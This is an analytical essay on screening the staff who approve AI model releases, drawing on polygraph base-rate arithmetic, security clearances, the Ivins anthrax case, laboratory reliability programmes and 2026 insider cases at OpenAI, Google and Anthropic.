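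It is unknown whether a polygraph would have caught Hanssen. Ames passed two, and Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who worked for Cuba, passed one in 1994 and kept spying until 2001. But people close to Ames and Hanssen had noticed the money years before their arrests. Checking the two men's bank statements would have cost less than a new detection technology and would probably have been more useful.

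### How many meant to spy when they were cleared

Research on American spies suggests that most became disloyal after they got their clearances. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, has collected cases going back to 1947, and few of the spies seem to have sought a clearance in order to spy. Ames had been at the CIA for more than twenty years when he first sold a secret. This fits Martin and Mercer's view that most known insiders turn after joining.

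Montes, one of the exceptions, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. A check of her debts or criminal record would not have revealed this, and the agency later promoted her for good work.

Initial vetting may be useful even though few known spies were infiltrators. Some would-be infiltrators fail it, and others presumably never apply. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American, to seek a job at the CIA. He came to the attention of the authorities during his application and went to prison without ever joining. The number of known infiltrators could be small because screening keeps most of them out, or because it clears infiltrators and never discovers them.

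### The polygraph example

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner tries to infer from changes in these responses whether the person is lying. In the late 1990s the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, planned to test about 800 employees. Congress extended the programme to about 20,000 by 2000. Laboratory staff continued to object, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on polygraphs (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

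*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a National Research Council committee, used 57 studies to measure the polygraph's accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the questions had clear answers. In these tests, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested had not practised beating the machine. The committee expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening employees, because a question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is much vaguer. An honest person may hesitate over it, and a dishonest one may find a way to interpret it innocently.

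The committee then worked through an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was better than a real polygraph could be expected to achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if one liar and one truthful person take the test, the liar gets the more suspicious score 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Examiners still have to choose the score at which someone fails. A sensitive threshold catches more spies than a lenient one but also fails more innocent people. The first four rows below come from the National Research Council, and the last two follow from them.

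| | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 8 / 1,606 = 0.50% | 2 / 41 = 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 2 / 8,394 = 0.024% | 8 / 9,959 = 0.080% |

At the sensitive threshold, the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of innocent people, but about 200 people fail for every spy it catches. Dividing 80% by 16% gives a likelihood ratio of 5, so a failed test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 5. Because those odds started at 1 to 999, they rise to only about 5 to 999, and a person who fails is still almost certainly innocent.

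At the lenient threshold, a failure is stronger evidence of spying, because only 0.4% of innocent people fail. It raises the probability that someone is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. A pass is almost no evidence of innocence, since it lowers the probability only to about 1 in 1,245, and 8 of the 10 spies pass and return to work.

The committee concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It found no more accurate test to follow a polygraph, whereas doctors can often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. It advised agencies that use polygraphs anyway to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further.

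### Fifty people with release authority

Suppose an AI developer has 50 people who can approve releases, edit system prompts or clear safety reports. If 1 in 1,000 such people is a spy, there is about a 5% chance that the group includes at least one. At the sensitive threshold, the company should expect about eight innocent people to fail the polygraph. The chance that no innocent person fails is about 1 in 6,000.

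The company would then have to decide what to do about the eight people who failed. Suspending them all would remove nearly a sixth of the people who make its most important decisions, quite possibly just before a launch. It could feasibly investigate all eight instead, since the group is so small. But if it already planned to investigate all 50, the polygraph would mainly help it decide whom to start with.

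The lenient threshold is much easier on the staff, with about an 18% chance that at least one innocent person fails. But a spy in the group would have an 80% chance of passing, and the company may then trust them more than it did before.

The base rate could be higher than 1 in 1,000, because a foreign government or a rival has more reason to place or recruit someone in these 50 posts than in 50 ordinary ones. If exactly one of the 50 is a spy, the base rate is 2%, and a person who fails has about a 9% chance of being the spy at the sensitive threshold and about a 51% chance at the lenient one. So the same result can justify a serious investigation in one group and mean very little in another. Nobody knows which base rate is closer to the truth at an AI developer.

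Even these figures overstate how well the test works, because they are based on an accuracy that the committee doubted and a spy who has not trained to beat it. Studies suggest that mental exercises such as silently counting backwards can alter the body's response to a question, according to IT World Canada. A trained agent of a foreign state is the sort of person who would practise them. The committee also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that look deceptive. At a company with many foreign-born researchers, false alarms might therefore fall most heavily on people who already face suspicion.

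The arithmetic also doesn't cover a manager who approves an unsafe model because she believes it is safe, or because her shares will be worth more after the launch. A polygraph question has to be about something she has done or is hiding, and a manager who believes the model is safe may have nothing to hide.

### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph reply that detecting lies is only part of its purpose. People who expect a test may decide not to spy, or not to apply for the job. Others confess during the interview to things that no background check had found. If the test deters or exposes enough people in these ways, it can be worthwhile even when its charts are poor evidence of lying.

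The committee largely accepted this. Based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, it thought polygraph testing was likely to have some use for deterrence and for drawing out admissions. The indirect evidence includes experiments in which people were more likely to admit embarrassing things when they believed a machine could tell if they were lying. The machine was fake, so its accuracy cannot have been the cause.

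This benefit depends on what people believe about the test. A spy who has read the committee's report, or whose handlers have, will fear the test less. Ames kept spying despite the prospect of a second test, and passed it. Nobody can count the people the test deterred, and the field reports are hard to interpret as evidence that it finds spies, because agencies can count any admission as a success, even one that has little to do with security, such as an applicant's admission to smoking marijuana at college.

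The committee also warned that too much faith in polygraphs can lead agencies to relax other precautions. At an AI developer, that might mean dropping a second approval for releases because everyone involved had passed a polygraph. The company would lose a check against both dishonest and careless approvals, and the polygraph does little to prevent either.

Most American AI developers could not screen their staff with polygraphs, because a 1988 law bars most private employers from doing so. *Lie Detector Roulette* (Mother Jones, 2002) reports that Senate testimony before the law passed estimated that 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing a test. The law exempts government agencies, which can also test some of their contractors' employees.

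### Clearing the people who run a company

A company's internal vetting normally doesn't cover the person at the top. For companies that do classified work, the US government addresses this through the facility clearance, a decision that the company, and not just an employee, can be trusted with classified information. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company. Officials then examine who owns and controls it, looking especially for foreign influence.

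The company's key managers must also hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's. They always include the senior management official (usually the chief executive) and the people in charge of security and the insider threat programme. These managers fill in the same questionnaire and go through the same adjudication as other applicants. If the chief executive cannot get a clearance, the company must give the responsibility to someone else or give up the classified work.

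Other directors and senior officers can sometimes remain uncleared, but the company must formally exclude them. Depending on the post, it certifies that they will have no access to classified information, or that their position does not let them harm its performance of classified contracts. The second condition limits influence, and an AI developer could write a similar rule that gives investors and directors no say in whether a model is released if they refuse to disclose outside interests.

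Under a facility clearance, a government agency independent of the company can check the person in charge and, if the result is bad, withhold contracts that the company wants. xAI had no such outside check when people suspected Elon Musk of shaping Grok's answers.

But the clearance covers only part of what matters for releases. Adjudicators ask whether the chief executive can be trusted with classified information. They would look for secret payments from a foreign government, and finding those would protect releases as well as secrets. They would not normally object to a large shareholding in his own company, though that is the most obvious reason he might approve a model too soon. A company can also put its classified work into a separate subsidiary with its own cleared managers, and leave the people who control its public chatbot without clearances.

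A government that grants clearances has interests of its own. It could withdraw a chief executive's clearance to punish him for criticising it, or to press for changes in a model's answers. Officials do sometimes use clearances this way, as the treatment of the executives at Voice of America's parent agency shows. A developer that depended heavily on classified contracts might find such pressure hard to resist.

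Rules for powerful people also depend on someone being willing to apply them. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim clearances of up to six months for some White House staff. According to a media report cited in a Homeland Security Newswire article, one of his closest aides then worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process, and repeatedly declined to begin it. She submitted the forms only after colleagues raised concerns and Trump intervened, and has since received a clearance. Nothing in that account suggests that she was disloyal. The article accepts that a new administration needs people quickly, but says that accepting a known risk is different from "choosing not to determine what that risk might be". A chief executive could easily make the same exception for a trusted deputy.

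An AI developer could reproduce the useful part of this arrangement without the government. Its board could hire an outside investigator to examine the chief executive's finances, foreign ties and conflicts of interest, and to report the results to independent directors. The directors would need the power to take release decisions away from him, and would have to apply the same criteria to him as to his subordinates. They would not have that power at a company whose founder controls the board, but a large customer might if its contract let it leave when the founder refused the check.

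## Bruce Ivins and reliability checks in pathogen laboratories

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI eventually named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for the US Army since 1980, as the only person responsible. The Army had cleared him to handle anthrax without knowing about his long psychiatric history. The case concerns access to dangerous material, so it bears only indirectly on release authority at an AI developer. But laboratories' checks against this danger assess whether a person is fit to do the job soundly, which matters just as much for someone who approves releases.

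### The case against Ivins

Ivins worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He died after an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to indict him, so no court tried the charge. The government closed the case in February 2010 and set out its argument in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). A flask of anthrax spores in Ivins's laboratory, labelled RMR-1029, was central to that argument.

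The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an independent review requested by the FBI, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. Genetic tests were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. Some of the mutations shared by the letters and the flask might have arisen separately in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The spores also had not come straight from the flask, since someone would have had to grow at least one new batch first. The committee could not tell how much skill this took, or whether it took days or months. It did not examine the rest of the criminal investigation and offered no view on Ivins's guilt. The *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* said that the case rested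 on the investigation as a whole.

Other people may also have been able to reach the spores. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes two government security reviews of Fort Detrick that stayed secret for more than nine years. The reviews found that new employees worked with deadly germs before anyone had checked their backgrounds, that personnel lists included dozens of people who had left, and that the laboratory did not adequately control its stocks. Some members of Congress doubted the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). The FBI may well be right, but no defence lawyer had the chance to challenge its case, so any lesson that depends on his guilt is uncertain.

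### What people knew about him

In July 2009 the federal judge Royce Lamberth authorised the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011) records. Its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross, for which Ivins had volunteered. They had hundreds of pages of his sealed medical records, some from as early as 1978.

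The most serious early warning came from a psychiatrist who treated Ivins about a year before the Army hired him and saw a dangerous side that he hid from others. According to CBS News' *Panel*, Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, so it never reached USAMRIID. The laboratory's doctors therefore had no reason to ask about his past. But Ivins did name the psychiatrist on his background check forms, and the investigators never interviewed her or read her records.

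The managers who hired Ivins did not ask for his psychiatric records either, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a "secret"-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax, if officials had known about it. The panel also found that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour after he was hired, according to the Washington Times (2011).

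In 2000, the year before the attacks, Ivins told at least one co-worker by email that he had paranoid and delusional thoughts, according to court documents released in August 2008. A colleague who receives such a message has to choose between protecting a friend's privacy and making a report that could end the friend's career.

The influence of his professional standing on his supervisors is harder to establish. He was one of the Army's leading anthrax specialists, and in 2003 he received one of its highest civilian awards for his work on the anthrax vaccine. He also helped the FBI examine the attack letters, much as Robert Hanssen had helped the bureau look for a spy. The panel found that he came across in public as harmlessly eccentric, and people at Fort Detrick knew him as a juggler and church organist. A supervisor who already respects a scientist can easily dismiss odd behaviour as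 eccentricity. His good work probably also reassured colleagues about his stability.

The warning that finally led to action came from outside the laboratory, when Ivins made threats in a group therapy session in July 2008. The authorities then had him committed to hospital. Reynolds (2011), in *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*, quotes the panel's view that only this commitment prevented a mass shooting.

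### A review that began with his guilt

KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) quotes the panel as saying that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". This holds only if Ivins sent the letters. The panel found the FBI's case persuasive, and Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that the panel's review might be the closest substitute for a trial. It was not a very close substitute, because Gregory Saathoff, the psychiatrist who led the panel, had advised the FBI during the anthrax investigation. A transcript from the University of Virginia (2023) describes him as a specialist who had worked with the bureau since 1996.

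A commentary in The Hospitalist objects that professional guidelines warn psychologists against holding two roles of this kind, because doing so can bias their opinions without their noticing. It adds that most of the panel's behavioural experts were not certified in forensic psychiatry, and that Ivins's distasteful traits might persuade readers of his guilt. The reasoning risks becoming circular if readers find the accusation more believable because of his strange behaviour, then see that behaviour as a warning because of the accusation.

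The panel also worked with hindsight, starting with Ivins, who was believed to have killed five people, and searching his past for warning signs. An employer, like a polygraph examiner, has to pick out a rare offender among many harmless people. To know whether these signs were useful predictors, the panel would have needed the records of scientists with similar histories who did no harm. It also read files that a court opened only after his death, which no employer could have demanded in that form.

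According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believes such a profile exists. Its criticism is narrower and holds up even if Ivins was innocent: he had told investigators whom to ask about his mental health, and they should have asked her before the Army let him work with anthrax.

### How a reliability programme works

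A *personnel reliability programme* checks whether people who handle dangerous material are trustworthy, stable and competent, at the start and for as long as they do the work. The US government first developed such programmes for nuclear and chemical weapons, where they operated alongside guards, safety rules and inventories. Some laboratories later adopted them for *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins whose possession federal law restricts. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on the misuse of biological research, describes the usual parts of these programmes in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

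The first step is certification. Before a scientist gets access, the laboratory collects references, employment records and the results of a background investigation, and often of a credit check and a drug test. Some programmes add a security clearance or a polygraph. An official then decides whether to certify the scientist. At some laboratories this official mostly processes paperwork, while at others they weigh advice from doctors and security staff.

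Scientists undergo medical and behavioural review during certification and after it. A doctor may read a scientist's complete medical records, and a psychologist may test for serious disorders. The laboratory repeats some of these checks through annual physical examinations, random drug tests and reviews of any new medication. Medication that causes drowsiness can be as relevant to the review as a criminal record.

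Between these reviews, the programme relies on reports from staff. Scientists must report changes in their own health or circumstances, and colleagues and supervisors must report behaviour that worries them. The NSABB wrote that most worrying behaviour is temporary and has a personal cause, such as a divorce or a death in the family. It wanted laboratories to train staff in what to report and to whom, protect people who report in good faith, and guard against malicious reports.

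The last part is temporary removal, in which a scientist who is ill or under severe strain stops working with the agents, does other work, and returns when fit. The NSABB wanted scientists to be able to choose this themselves, without stigma, and supervisors to keep the reason as private as they could. Without this option, a supervisor with doubts about a scientist can only ignore the doubts or end the scientist's career.

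Suppose a virologist's husband dies and she begins taking sleeping pills. The following week she mislabels two samples, and a colleague tells the laboratory's doctor. She does desk work for two months and then returns to the laboratory. Nobody has accused her of anything, and the colleague has probably helped her.

A loyalty check looks for obligations or betrayals that the person has every reason to hide. A well-founded finding of disloyalty usually ends the person's access for good. A reliability check looks for a condition that can come and go, and it works best when the person cooperates. A sober, punctual and careful agent of a foreign government would pass it, just as the maintainer of XZ Utils accepted Jia Tan's careful work.

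If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, he was disloyal, because he violated the duties of his post to serve his own interests. The panel attributed the attacks to revenge and a desire for personal and professional validation. But no foreign power was paying him, so a loyalty check would have had no such link to find. A reliability check could have barred him from working with anthrax because of his psychiatric history, without anyone having to predict a crime.

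### Whether any test predicts dangerous conduct

After the FBI identified Ivins in 2008, several government groups considered whether every laboratory with select agents should have a formal reliability programme. According to the National Research Council's *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability*, many proposals aimed to identify dangerous people before they could act. In May 2009 the NSABB advised against a compulsory national programme. It found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify an insider threat.

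The board began by listing what it would want in a person with access:

- no felony convictions
- no terrorist ties
- no history of professional misconduct
- emotional stability and sound judgement
- a positive attitude to safety and security rules
- no vulnerability to coercion

It considered these requirements reasonable, but some were very hard to measure objectively. It was also unclear whether people who met them were less likely to become insider threats.

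Psychological testing often detects major mental illness but is much worse at detecting subtler problems, and the board judged that identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". A clearance investigation can discover debts, affairs and foreign contacts, but none of these shows that a person would give in to blackmail. The board thought credit checks were useless because graduate students and senior professors have such different finances. Medical examinations help keep laboratory work safe, but the board knew of no evidence that they protect against insider threats.

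These findings do not prove that the tests fail. Insider attacks are so rare that measuring whether a test prevents them would be very difficult. Suppose, using invented numbers, that laboratories would otherwise suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and that a new test halves the risk. If attacks occur at random, the chance of seeing none in the next 20 years is 61% with this test and 37% with a useless one. Someone who at first thought the test equally likely to be useful or useless should be only 62% confident that it works after 20 years without an attack.

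The NSABB also held its preferred measure, engaged leadership, to a lower standard of evidence than psychological tests. By engaged leadership it meant managers who know their staff, take security seriously and build close teams. The board called this the approach most often cited as effective, based on what it heard from the people it consulted, many of whom ran laboratories, but it offered no data comparable to what it wanted from the tests. Engaged leadership may also make problems harder to detect, because people in close teams may be slower to report a friend.

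Since the anthrax attacks, everyone with access to select agents has had to pass a *security risk assessment*, a federal check for criminal convictions, terrorist ties and certain other disqualifying facts. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed. That could be because the check looks for things that few people have, but the board also interpreted this figure generously, inferring that employers were already screening out unsuitable people or that the check deterred them from applying. The check's mental health rule covered people whom a court had found mentally incompetent or whom the authorities had committed to an institution. Having seen a psychiatrist was not enough, so Ivins's early history as the panel described it would not by itself have excluded him.

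The government had not briefed the NSABB on the reliability questions in the Ivins investigation, so the board gave its advice without knowing that investigators had ignored the name of his psychiatrist. Several members also had an interest in the outcome because they ran research institutes that would have had to pay for new checks. Culp (2013) accused much of the microbiology profession, including its funders and regulators, of playing down the insider problem and indulging in wishful thinking after the FBI named Ivins.

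The board had good reasons to worry that heavy checks would do harm. Talented young scientists can choose other fields, and the checks could push research on dangerous diseases out of universities or out of the country, leaving the country less prepared for natural outbreaks and attacks. The board also feared that reliability measures might isolate these researchers from other scientists and so increase the insider threat. That last argument is speculative, but the others would apply to an AI developer whose safety researchers could easily find work elsewhere.

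At the board's public meeting in April 2009, laboratories that had tried a two-person rule complained that it took a lot of staff time, and small ones said they did not have enough people. An AI developer makes far fewer release decisions than a laboratory has working hours, so requiring a second approver would take much less staff time than requiring a second scientist in the room whenever a colleague opens a freezer.

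### Suitability rules for the most dangerous agents

The government eventually chose a compromise. A 2012 rule, issued in part by APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, placed the most dangerous select agents, including anthrax, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards.

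The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* names three kinds of insider that these rules are meant to stop. One poses as a genuine researcher to infiltrate a laboratory, another gives in to coercion or manipulation, and a third has a legitimate job there and misuses the agents. The rules therefore address both loyalty and reliability. The program requires each laboratory to give staff ways to report their own problems and those of colleagues, monitor people continuously, and brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

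The government requires a process but leaves laboratories considerable freedom over its content. Laboratories must run an occupational health programme, but it does not have to monitor employees' illnesses or medication, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. This fits the NSABB's view that no single test should be compulsory. It also means that two laboratories can both comply even if one asks detailed questions about mental health and the other asks almost none.

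The emphasis on monitoring is better supported than the choice of tests. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed their initial screening. Colleagues who work with someone every day are the most likely to notice a later change.

### When disclosure costs people their work

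Critics of reliability programmes object that staff will hide an illness if they could lose their work by reporting it. Ivins had a strong motive to leave his history off his medical forms, where the laboratory relied on his own answers. If the panel was right that his history would have disqualified him from holding a clearance, a full answer would have ended his work with anthrax.

The same fear can also discourage colleagues from reporting concerns. Participants at the NSABB's meeting worried about having to tell the government whenever they restricted someone's access, because this could damage the person's reputation and weaken the trust a laboratory group needs. If a report to a supervisor leads to a permanent federal record, a colleague with only a slight concern will probably say nothing.

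A strict rule can therefore make a laboratory less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 staff become unfit for sensitive work in a year. If they can step aside without penalty, 7 come forward. If stepping aside ends their careers, only 2 do, and the laboratory's tests and monitoring must find 5 of the other 8 to bring the total to 7. The NSABB's findings give little reason to expect the tests to find that many.

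But removal without blame depends on people recognising that they are unwell and wanting to return to work. It helps much less with someone hiding a condition that would rightly end their access permanently. The panel wanted people with access to consent to the release of their medical records, so an employer would not have to rely on the applicant's own account. This could have worked with Ivins. But if scientists expect an employer to read everything they tell a psychiatrist, some will avoid psychiatrists, and their illnesses will go untreated and unrecorded.

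A sensible compromise is to treat an applicant's medical history differently from problems that arise on the job. Before granting access, an employer can ask for consent to contact the clinicians an applicant names, and an independent doctor can read the records and tell the employer only whether the person is fit for the post. If an employee later has a temporary problem, the employer should remove them only temporarily and protect their pay and seniority. People will still hide some serious conditions, but fewer will have a reason to hide temporary problems.

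An AI developer could easily adopt the second half of this. A release reviewer who has just lost a parent could hand her decisions to a deputy the company had named in advance, without giving a reason or losing her bonus or shares. The company would have to prevent managers from using this procedure to remove her. Michael Pack used security clearances that way at Voice of America's parent agency, and a claim that a reviewer is too stressed to judge a model would be even easier to make. An involuntary removal should therefore require the opinion of a doctor who does not report to the launch team.

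Peer reporting is weakest when the person being reported is powerful. The NSABB noted that students and junior researchers may be reluctant to report a senior scientist, and it advised laboratories to decide at the outset who should receive such reports. At an AI developer, the exhausted or unstable person may be the chief executive, so staff would need to know in advance which director to call.

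## Espionage cases and nationality limits at US AI developers, 2026

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in a meeting room that the company's executives used. Four months earlier the US government had restricted access to two of Anthropic's models for foreign citizens, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Both events concern access to secrets, and nobody alleges that Alfozan had release or editorial authority or tried to influence a release. But they have added to the pressure on AI developers to screen staff by nationality, including those who test models and decide whether to release them.

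### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, in July 2025. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reported that he was an engineering lead who worked on the company's platform for AI agents. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches the offices for listening devices found a recorder behind a television, plugged into a USB port and hidden in toilet paper. OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, although its main component sells for $24 on Amazon.

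Prosecutors say that Alfozan planted the recorder on about 28 September. No camera filmed this, but The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* describes other evidence in the criminal complaint. In the days before, someone had used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. Some questions included details of this device, such as its unique network address. If the complaint is accurate, whoever typed them almost certainly handled the recorder.

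A camera installed in the room after the discovery filmed Alfozan on 5 October, apparently looking behind the television. Forlini sees his return as a continued security failure, since OpenAI said it had restricted his access to parts of the office. But the company was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI, and investigators may have wanted to see whether he would come back for the device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

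The case looked like espionage at first. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. He agreed, but wanted to wait until he had received his OpenAI shares. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*, the court filing does not say whether the royal asked him to record anything. His lawyer at the time said Alfozan had booked the flight in advance and asked people not to make assumptions about him because he is Saudi.

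The government's position has since weakened. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he thought Alfozan might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported that Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story". The only charge is illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

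At the November hearing, prosecutors also said they had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. OpenAI had recovered no files from the recorder behind the television, so these recordings presumably came from somewhere else. He may have hidden another device or recorded meetings he attended. Prosecutors added that he had trade-secret material on his computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. That alone does not show theft, because an engineer needs such material for his job.

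### What a background check could have found

Alfozan's record would have impressed most employers, and a screener who checked his identity, degrees and past jobs would probably have found nothing to worry about. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, took a master's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, and had been an intern at Microsoft and SAP, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He had spent five years as an engineer at Meta and helped start a logistics company in San Francisco. He became a US permanent resident in 2020.

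A check of his outside ties might have raised questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports that a venture capital firm in Riyadh lists him as a venture partner, and that he joined around the same time as a Saudi prince. If he already had this role in July 2025, OpenAI could have asked what he did for the firm and what he received for it. He also told a podcast that he hoped to gain expertise in America before going home, and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had advised him to do so in 2016. But many honest people who work abroad plan to return, and a government that wants to build an AI industry will naturally try to recruit them.

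The messages with the royal were private, so OpenAI could have learned of them only by regularly asking staff about contact with foreign officials, and only if Alfozan had answered truthfully. If he had lied, the company would at least have had a reason to dismiss him if it later discovered the messages.

A physical search found the recorder without anyone first suspecting Alfozan. A more secure door might have prevented the problem. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say Alfozan entered it at least twice without authority. He also allegedly used an OpenAI productivity tool to look up where executives met and which of them were likely to see Saudi ministers. An alert on such questions could have drawn attention to him earlier, though an engineer planning a business trip might ask some of them innocently.

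A hidden recorder could help an outsider gain influence over the people who approve models, though searching rooms for microphones cannot expose someone who approves an unsafe model. In the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, security consultant Randy Watt says intruders may also be looking for personal secrets to use for blackmail. An executive who had passed every check could become disloyal after someone recorded a compromising conversation.

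### Employees' complaints about security

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects they did not work on. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies cannot risk slowing down for the sake of security.

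OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. A spokesperson said that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". OpenAI found the recorder within about two days, which partly supports this claim, but the 540 alleged recordings suggest that it may have missed others. One person told Reuters that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

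In one of the complaints, three people said that staff often modified the sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models, and that OpenAI did not always check those changes for security problems. They worried that outsiders could attack the tools. Unchecked changes could also affect release decisions, because someone who can alter a testing environment may be able to alter the results. An honest executive could then approve a dangerous model based on false evidence. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

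Outsiders can also take over the accounts of employees who have done nothing wrong. In July three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared code. Vetting those employees more thoroughly would not have kept the researchers out.

### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer and Chinese national, of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology. Unlike the claims about Alfozan, the central accusation against Ding has been proved at trial. The details of how he did it come mostly from the 2024 indictment, which charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the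 indictment.

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he began copying files about three years later and uploaded more than 500 of them over roughly a year. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he allegedly avoided detection by pasting the material into a note-taking application, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to his own cloud account. Meanwhile he was secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded.

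Google learned of some uploads in December 2023. Ding told an internal investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. That week, prosecutors said, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office three times so that he appeared to be there. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon discovered that he had presented his company at an investor conference in China.

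If the thefts began in 2022, even a perfect investigation in 2019 would have found no sign of them. A later check of his business interests might have uncovered the start-ups, because founding a company and pitching it to investors leaves traces. In the Wall Street Journal article, Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insiders, similarly says that verifying someone's identity once and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in saying so, but most of the American spies who held security clearances also began spying after their first check.

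Ding's case concerns only theft, but a developer should also look for undisclosed interests like his companies when vetting someone with release authority. A manager with a secret stake in a rival could profit from delaying a model.

### The Commerce Department's letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers most US export controls, wrote to Anthropic about its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the letter required a licence before the company could export or transfer either model to any other country or give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. It also had to bar its own foreign staff from using the models.

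The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The agreement applied only to those two models, so the government could still send a similar letter about another model or to another developer. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier proposed barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, and that the industry's objections had kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

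The letter restricted access, but in practice the government also took over a release decision for 18 days. Vetting Anthropic's staff would not have prevented that. The restriction may also have worsened Anthropic's own decisions, since a foreign researcher who could not open a model could not test it or check a colleague's claims about it.

The *deemed export* rule is the basis for controlling access inside the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer, the law treats this as an export to China. Defence and semiconductor companies have worked under the rule for decades, but AI models complicate it because they can generate controlled information on request. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon may receive such information in its answers. Some of the people who produce the evidence for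 release decisions are therefore among those most exposed to the rule.

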